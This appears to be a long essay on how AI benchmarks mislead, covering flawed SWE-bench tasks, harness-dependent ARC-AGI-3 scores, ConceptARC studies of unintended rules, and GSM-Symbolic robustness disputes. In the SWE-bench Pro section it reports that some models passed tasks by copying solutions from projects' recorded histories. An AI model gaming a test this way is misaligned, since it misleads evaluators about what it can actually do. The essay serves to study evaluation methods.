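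The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for a model, and defective problems are likely to be among them. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the models may have had little room to improve. A single score can contain errors in both directions, since defective tests lower it and contamination raises it.

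OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best models' scores on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the filter may have missed some.

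If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them, equal to at least a tenth of all tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models could have passed others by remembering or copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

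OpenAI conducted both audits, and it sells models that these benchmarks rank. It published examples that readers can check, but its reviewers used their own judgement to decide on individual tasks. One outside check supports OpenAI's findings. A commenter quoted in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the whole set and considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

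### The software around the model

Even when the test items are sound, a score depends on the harness, the software that passes the test to the model, keeps a record and carries out the model's actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

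With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and used a feature called compaction to shorten long histories. The two headline figures are the best result with each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. The difference is also large when this setting is the same:

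| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

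ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what such differences show. ARC Prize says that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. By this reasoning, Astra's lower score shows a lack of robustness, because changing the harness didn't alter the right moves or make the games impossible. OpenAI replies that its products keep the reasoning, so a test that doesn't keep it reveals little about how the models work in practice. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to all customers, but rejects software built for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he concedes that different settings for different companies create a "potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if everyone reports settings and cost.

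Someone comparing models from several companies needs scores from the Standard harness, while someone building a product on Astra learns more from the harness that resembles the product. Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless, but many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW, the technology site that published it, had done so too. When both models used the Standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

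ARC Prize also says that even the 99.9% score is limited evidence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a computer. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### The conditions of use as part of the claim

If harness, items and setting all affect a score, a statement such as "this model is 96% accurate" is incomplete. Lin and colleagues argue that the conditions of use are "part of the claim itself", not a qualification to add later. They propose an evaluation contract, in which the people making a claim state what ability they mean, what they measured, how often the system had a chance to fail, who will use it and where, how the data were produced, and what the comparison is.

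A contract for the sepsis model at Tufts would have to state that nurses act on alerts hour by hour. The relevant AUROC would then be 0.62 rather than the 0.86 for whole hospital stays, and nobody would have expected the alarm to perform at the higher level.

Mukundan and colleagues use the detection of diabetic retinopathy as an example of a well-supported claim. The disease has a clinical definition and causes changes visible in photographs of the retina, and a 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues found that a program's results agreed well with those of eye specialists. This justifies the claim that the program detects the disease in such photographs. It doesn't yet justify using the program to decide on referrals in a particular clinic, where image quality and patients may differ. In the Thai clinics, for example, every rejected picture led to a referral.

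A developer could misuse the argument by narrowing the claim after every failure. The claim that a model "reads road signs in a mild climate, in photographs from this camera" may be true, but it doesn't help a customer with snowy roads. Accurate claims prevent false expectations, but the model still has to improve before that customer can use it.

The argument also leaves open why a test can work for people but not for AI systems. Someone who passes a driving test in summer can usually read road signs in winter, so examiners don't need to repeat the test in snow. Burden similarly points out that a dog would score zero on an intelligence test that is valid for people, partly because dogs can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. So a test's validity depends on who takes it. Mitchell could therefore accept most of the criticism of benchmarks and add that human exams mislead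 us about AI systems because the systems lack the concepts that connect one human skill to another.

### What rankings and correlations show

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that many of these faults affect all models alike. A broken task lowers everyone's score, so the best model may still come first. Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of image models hardly changed on new photographs. Contamination threatens rankings more, because one model may have seen more of the test than another.

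A second defence is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for the analysis. They compared rankings using the Spearman correlation. If d₁ to dₙ are the differences between each model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another, and no models tie, then

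ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + dₙ²) / [n × (n² − 1)].

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings, and −1 for reversed rankings. On benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, the rankings generally correlated strongly for both older and newer models. A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore unlikely to be due to quirks of its items.

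The same result makes it hard to tell which ability a benchmark measures. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so the two kinds of test may measure much the same thing. One general level of ability could produce this pattern, and Desai and colleagues did not separate out its effect. A shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

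Safety benchmarks agreed much less. On tests of bias or of refusing harmful requests, correlations between benchmarks with the same stated subject were often near zero or negative. The tests may be poor, or words like "bias" may cover several different things. In one question from BBQ, a popular bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

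Rankings can also depend on small details of the set-up. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study, on the 14 benchmarks the two studies shared. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of these, but only 0.25 on the other four, where a correct answer in the wrong format could count as an error. The comparison covered just three models, so these figures are rough.

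Even a perfect correlation does not show how often a model fails in a particular place. Suppose three models score 90%, 85% and 80% on a benchmark, and are right in 60%, 55% and 50% of cases at a clinic. The rankings are identical, so ρ is 1. The clinic can use the benchmark to find the best of the three, but that model will be wrong in four cases out of ten.

More realistic correlations make the choice of model less certain. If ρ is 0.8 and scores follow a bell curve, then for two models picked at random, the one that scores higher on the benchmark will do worse in the clinic about one time in five. The risk is greater for models with similar scores, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between. Desai and colleagues' models were much more varied, with the open ones ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Strong correlations across such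 a range don't show that a benchmark can separate the top two or three models, or that any of them is reliable enough for the clinic. The clinic would have to test reliability in a trial with its own patients.

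## Do correct answers rest on the intended concepts?

A clinic that tests a model on its own patients learns how often the model is right, but not whether it is right for reasons that will still hold after the patients or the equipment change. Mitchell thinks AI systems often reach correct answers without the concepts a person would use, and she expects such answers to be fragile. A test score can't show whether a system used those concepts, because a correct answer counts the same however the system reached it.

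### Performance and competence

In psychology, performance is the observed score on a task, and competence is the underlying ability that the task should reveal. Performance can understate or overstate competence. Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later psychologists think that babies know this at a much younger age, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements. If so, their performance understates their competence. When a student has memorised the answers to an exam, their performance overstates their competence.

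Mitchell discusses Piaget's babies in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a summary of her lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. She wants AI researchers to adopt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, and gives six principles:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in a machine.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to test the alternatives.
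3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability carries over.
4. Ask how the system arrives at its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the errors, and publish negative results.

Her model of a control experiment concerns Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous in 1904. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected his trainer of signalling, but Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression.

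Asking Hans more sums would not have revealed that he was relying on the questioner, as long as every questioner knew the answers. Pfungst had to separate the sum from the presence of someone who knew the answer, since the two normally occurred together. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia.

### The ConceptARC study

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on core knowledge, such as the concepts of object and number and simple spatial relations. (ARC-AGI-3, the set of games where the choice of harness mattered so much, is a successor.) After a prize contest in 2024, a pre-release version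 of OpenAI's model o3 scored 88% on 100 such puzzles.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models find the concepts that the puzzles are about. It tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". For each puzzle, a model had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words.

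The models received the puzzles in two versions, text and images. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9 that stood for colours. In some runs, the models could also write and run Python programs. The human results came from an earlier study in which people solved the puzzles online and saw only images.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
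|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

o3 did slightly better than people on the text version. But these scores also depend on things other than ability, such as answer format. Claude often used the wrong format, and its score on the text version without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the team accepted other formats.

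The team then sorted the stated rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept behind the puzzle. An unintended rule fits all the example pairs but doesn't use that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. The following figures cover only puzzles with a correct grid, and the models could use Python:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
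| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. But nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to sort. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, since someone with the right idea can still write an unclear rule, but the missing and unclear rules make the size of the difference uncertain.

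When the puzzles were shown as images, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. Like Piaget's babies, they seem to have failed some puzzles for reasons unrelated to the ability the test was meant to measure.

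### One puzzle, four rules

In one puzzle, several coloured objects are arranged one above another, and the solver has to remove the top and bottom ones. A human participant gave this rule, and so did Claude, working from text. o3 proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which didn't fit every example.

Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and delete the first two. This fitted every example, but only because the top and bottom objects happened to come first in that order. Gemini got the wrong answer on the test grid. A person looking at the picture could not have thought of this rule, because blue comes before red only in the digital code, where blue is 1 and red is 2.

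An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the middle colour in a row. Claude looked for the colours that occurred least often and returned the one with the second-lowest number. The answer was correct, so the score did not show that Claude had missed the idea of a middle.

Beger and colleagues do not call unintended rules errors, because a few examples always fit several rules. The pictures of stars and moons, for instance, fit both a rule based on shape and one based on position. People usually agree on one rule because they look for objects and simple relations first. A model that uses an unintended rule differs from people in this respect, which matters if they expect it to handle new cases as they would.

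### What people saw and what the models saw

People saw pictures, while the high model scores came from text, so the differences between people and models may partly reflect the format. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use the same shortcuts if they had to solve the puzzles as tables of digits, which nobody has tested. They argue that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in AI relied on text scores, so those claims need to be checked on text.

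That is a good reply to those claims, but the format may still explain part of the difference. The models' rules contained words such as "object" and "shape" less often than people's rules did, and "cell", "row" and "number" more often. A solver who receives rows of numbers has more reason to write about them.

In a small additional test, the team gave GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, the same puzzles with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "!", "?" and "&". On the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The rules of the puzzles had not changed, so a model that relied only on objects and their positions should have done equally well.

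The team suspects that GPT-5.2 had trained on ARC puzzles in their usual digital format and had come to depend too much on that format. But the model may also be worse at reading grids of punctuation marks. Asking it to copy such grids would show how much of the drop in performance comes from misreading them.

### Stated rules as evidence

A model's stated rule may not reflect how it solved a puzzle. The team checked whether each rule described the grid the model had produced, even if that grid was wrong. In the text version, the rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of cases. Rules unrelated to the answers would have matched much less often, but a model that found its answer in some other way and then made up a rule to fit it would pass the same check. Mitchell calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation.

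The rules also varied between attempts. When the team ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the overall shares of intended and unintended rules stayed about the same, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. The results therefore measure how often a model uses unintended rules, but not which puzzles it has understood.

Sorting the rules also requires judgement. Four people independently sorted 192 rules and agreed with one another 84.8% of the time on average. This is good agreement, but some of the smaller differences between models could depend on who sorted the rules.

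### Ten test grids for each rule

A model with the right rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. They tested eight models that anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid for 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.2%.

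The last figure works like pass^k, but with new grids instead of repeated attempts. It would be 63.5% if Qwen solved either all ten grids of a puzzle or none, and about 1% if it had the same independent chance of solving each grid. Mistakes in drawing the grids also lower the figure, so the low result doesn't mean that Qwen had the wrong rule for most puzzles. A model that always has the right rule but draws only 90% of the grids correctly would get all ten right for about 35% of the puzzles.

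The new puzzles may also be harder than the old ones. The eight models averaged 54.4% accuracy on the original ConceptARC and 31.2% on the new collection, but the originals have been public since 2023 and may have been in the training data. Mondorf and colleagues checked every new puzzle by hand, and an independent annotator recognised the intended concept in 96.75% of them, though this doesn't show how many of the puzzles people would solve.

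The team trained a small network, with about 18 million adjustable numbers, from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58.3%, more than any of the large models, which had only three. This supports the broad-data view in one respect, since more examples of a rule made the network apply it much more consistently.

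Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models, which provides the kind of evidence most needed for Mitchell's argument. They recorded a model's internal state after it had read each puzzle's three examples, then measured how often the state for one puzzle was closer to that for a second puzzle sharing a property with it than to that for a third puzzle without the property. Chance is 50%. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure reached 73.4% when the shared property was the required operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% when it was the ConceptARC concept.

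The model therefore seems to form some abstractions, though they correspond more closely to operations than to concepts such as "inside and outside". Visual similarity between the grids explained little of the result. But the team hasn't shown that the model uses these states to solve the puzzles. One way to test this would be to change a state and see whether the answer changes.

### Five uses of one rule

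Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, therefore adapted the method that Mancoridis and colleagues had used for concepts such as "slant rhyme". For each of 400 public ARC puzzles, a model had to use the rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
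- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a changed grid to a possible original

The five models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. They scored 63% to 89% on the ordinary task of producing the right grid, but succeeded in all five other uses for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Claude fell from about 88% on the ordinary task to 38% on all five other uses. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score, 63%, but its 39% on all five other uses was about the same as Claude's.

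Part of this fall occurs because a model that has to pass five tests has more chances to fail. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore compared two ways of running the same number of tests on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses. Testing each use once revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when testing one use five times. The difference almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) without the task of inventing a new pair.

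Most of the failures on these puzzles look like ordinary unreliability rather than a missing concept. But the choice of puzzles makes this result likely, because the 20 exclude any puzzle for which GPT-5.4 could write the program but could never repair a broken pair.

The same puzzles are also evidence that a model can have a rule and fail to use it. When the team tested GPT-5.4's programs on up to 10,000 additional grids each, none of the results changed. But when the team repeated the other uses with new grids, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles. Queloz and Beckmann similarly compare a model to a jury, in which a sound procedure exists but doesn't always determine the verdict.

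Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer in another use was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time. This figure has limited value because a program that is right on every grid must disagree with any wrong answer, but it does show that most of these errors did not come from consistently applying a wrong rule. The model also wrote its program and gave its other answers in separate sessions, so it had to work out the rule again each time and may have arrived at different rules.

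The five models succeeded in all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time on 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand. The team kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, and those colleagues only had to produce the grid. Nobody knows how often ordinary people would succeed in all five uses, so the size of the gap between people and models is unknown here too.

Models from early 2026 therefore still show a gap between their ordinary scores and their ability to apply a rule more widely. It is less clear whether they still state unintended rules as often as o3 did, because neither of the newer studies sorted stated rules by hand. Beger, Yi and Mitchell also generally used low reasoning-effort settings to save money, and the models they tested predate GPT-6 Astra.

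### The dispute over letter strings

Mitchell admires how psychologists challenge one another's experiments. In 2007, one team reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that babies chose whichever puppet appeared in the scenes with bouncing. The first team replied in 2015 that the second team's scenes had made the climber's goal hard to recognise. In 2024, a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. AI researchers rarely have such exchanges, but they have had one about analogies.

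In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better overall than 57 university students on letter puzzles like those that Mitchell's program Copycat had solved. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply on most problems with a made-up alphabet and larger steps between letters, while people still did well.

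Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people and three models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new places or replaced the letters with symbols. Suppose *e* and *m* have swapped places, so that *m* follows *d* and *e* follows *l*. If *abcd* changes to *abcm*, then *ijkl* should change to *ijke*. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *ijkm*.

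On simple problems, people did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models did much worse. On more complex problems, both did poorly with any alphabet, so the difference was smaller.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered alphabets test something besides analogy. A model has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list to solve the problems, and language models are known to be bad at counting. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people. GPT-4 followed a different but valid rule in 46% of its errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

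If this argument is right, the models had the competence to make the analogies all along, and they performed poorly because they failed at counting, a secondary part of the task. However, the version of GPT-4 with code could also reason at length before answering, while Webb and colleagues had told the version without code to give only its answer. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from counting and how much from reasoning in steps. The researchers also graded the version with code on only 120 problems, too few to rule out a modest difference between its performance and people's.

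Two of Lewis and Mitchell's results suggest that counting isn't the whole explanation. The models were usually right when asked which letter comes directly before or after another in the altered alphabets, though a model may still fail to find the next letter when this is only one step in a larger problem. But Lewis and Mitchell also used number puzzles, which don't require finding positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. In these, the solver fills a gap in a small table of digits. When the gap was moved from its usual place in the bottom right corner, the models' accuracy fell sharply and people's did not.

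Replacing the digits in these tables with symbols, however, made little difference to people or models, so the models did not depend equally on every familiar feature of the puzzles. The evidence in this dispute covers only models up to GPT-4, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason in steps, so we can infer little from it about current models.

Children are another useful comparison because they have practiced puzzles less than adults and have read only a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, made this comparison in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2026).

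### Do unintended rules lead to failure?

Unintended rules matter for robustness only if models that use them fail more often on new cases. The ConceptARC study permits a first check, because a model states its rule from the examples and then has to apply it to a new grid. The following shares come from recalculating the published percentages for the text version with Python:

| Rule the model stated | o3: correct grids | Gemini 2.5 Pro: correct grids | Claude Sonnet 4: correct grids |
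|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |
| Incorrect | 35% | 16% | 24% |

When o3 and Gemini used an intended rule, they were almost always right, but they were right only about half the time when they used an unintended rule that fitted every example equally well. This supports Mitchell's view that how a system gets its answers helps predict its failures.

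Puzzle difficulty could also produce this pattern. On a hard puzzle, a model may be more likely both to miss the intended rule and to make mistakes in drawing the grid, even if missing the rule doesn't cause the mistakes. It would be better to compare a model's attempts at the same puzzle, which is possible because a model often states an intended rule on one attempt and an unintended one on the next.

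Adding more test grids of the same kind might not be enough to show whether a model used the intended concept. In one puzzle about a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its own outline. Beger and colleagues note that this rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail only on grids where another shape fills as little or less of its outline than the bottom one.

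An experimenter therefore needs new grids on which the two rules give different answers, along with control grids on which they agree. In the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, the experimenter could make those two objects the largest. The intended rule would still remove them, but Gemini's rule would remove the two smallest objects. The model should receive these grids in the same session where it stated its rule, so that it doesn't have to work out the rule again.

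Suppose, with invented figures, that Gemini solves 90% of the control grids whichever rule it has stated. Suppose also that it solves 88% of the other grids after stating the intended rule but only 10% after stating the unintended one, and that most of its wrong answers are exactly those the stated rule would give. Then it very probably used the rule it stated. If it instead solves 88% of the other grids in both cases, we learn little from the stated rule about how it works.

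A study needs to both sort the stated rules and test each one on several grids, and the programs behind the newer collections can already produce new grids in large numbers. Beger and colleagues sorted the rules but had only one test grid for each, while Mondorf and colleagues had ten test grids but did not sort stated rules. Testing people on the same digits the models see would also show how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

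Even if the experiment confirmed that models follow their unintended rules, the practical damage would depend on how often those rules give different answers from the intended ones in use. In the cow example, relying on the background did not lower the program's score until it was used in a zoo.

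## Do small changes still break newer models?

If broader data and larger models are the cure, newer models should lose less accuracy than older ones did when an irrelevant detail changes.

### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple built a well-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, and turned each into a template in which names and numbers can be changed. Each template has conditions that keep the problems sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 new problems with known answers. They then read ten samples from each template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

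Most of the 25 models did worse on the new problems. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names in a problem had little effect on the average score, but changing the numbers lowered it. Contamination is one possible reason for the lower scores.

In a second test, the team added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, like the one about the smaller kiwis. Another problem lists what Liam pays for school supplies now and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off today's prices. The last column below shows accuracy with the clause divided by accuracy without it.

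| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.1% | 15.7% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 22.3% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 83% |

Among the three Gemma models, the larger ones were much more accurate but no better at ignoring the distracting clause. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring it, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, did best. So the strongest models of 2024 were already less sensitive than the weaker ones. The table can't show whether size, data or training in reasoning caused the difference, because OpenAI changed several of these at once and does not publish the details.

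Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that more data would help. They trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems, each with one more condition than usual. It became slightly better at such problems and worse at problems with two extra conditions. But they tested only one small model with one narrow kind of data, and the view that broad data helps doesn't imply much improvement from adding more of the same.

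### The statistical dispute

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR blog post by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, challenged the statistics behind the drop in scores when the numbers in the problems were changed. Apple's team had treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, although that score is only an estimate.

Phi-3-mini shows how much this matters. It scored 85.0% on the original problems and averaged 80.7% on the 50 new sets, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.94 points. If only the new sets are uncertain, the standard error is

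2.94 / √50 = 0.42 points,

and the drop of 4.3 points is ten times as large. But a score of 85% on 100 problems has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 3.6 points.

Compared with that, the drop is only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever the people in it are called. If o is the original problem and x the same problem with new names, an ideal reasoner should satisfy

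P(x correct | o correct) = 1 and P(x correct | o wrong) = 0.

Gemma 2 9B did not. It sometimes solved a problem with one set of names and failed with another.

This reply shows that the model is not an ideal reasoner, but that can be true even if its average score never drops. People aren't ideal reasoners either. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people's performance varies extremely little on such simple problems, but they did not test anyone.

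In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so it compares each original problem with its own 50 variants. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 separate tests at the 5% level.

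They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, which Apple's team had tried to avoid. To measure the effect, they added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

γ = log₁₀ n₁ + log₁₀ n₂ + …

A problem with the numbers 44 and 58 has a γ of 3.4, and one with 144 and 158 has a γ of 4.4. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for γ, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

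Apple's team had argued that arithmetic was too small a factor to matter. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. If a problem takes four independent calculations, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would explain 2.3 points of Gemma's 7.9-point drop, if any wrong calculation makes the final answer wrong.

The remaining drops had different patterns. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Gemma 2 9B and a model specialised in mathematics dropped only when the solved examples in the prompt had their usual wording. Długosz and colleagues can explain this only by patterns learned from the training data. They didn't test recent models or any with more than 30 billion parameters, and a drop that isn't statistically significant on 100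 templates may still be real. Even so, the effect of changing the numbers in a problem is much weaker evidence that models don't reason than the original paper suggested.

### The irrelevant clause in 2026

Adding an irrelevant clause had a far larger effect, and the dispute over significance hardly affects this result. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. Accuracy fell by about as much as in Apple's test.

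Many of these clauses were relevant, however. One said that reviewers had later counted three of a player's baskets as two points each instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. On those problems, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which chance could explain. The post argues that it was reasonable for the models to treat the clauses as relevant, because people seldom mention a detail in a mathematics problem for no reason.

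The post's result is more informative about the test than about the 2026 models in its title. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o did about as well on the filtered problems as the new models. Its large loss in Apple's test may therefore have come partly from ambiguous clauses. If so, later models had less of a weakness to overcome.

The filter may also have made the test too easy by removing the hardest distractions, since a clause that confuses AI models is more likely to look ambiguous to an AI auditor. A second auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two agreed poorly (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the losses in accuracy were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. With 117 problems and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a loss of a few points could go unnoticed.

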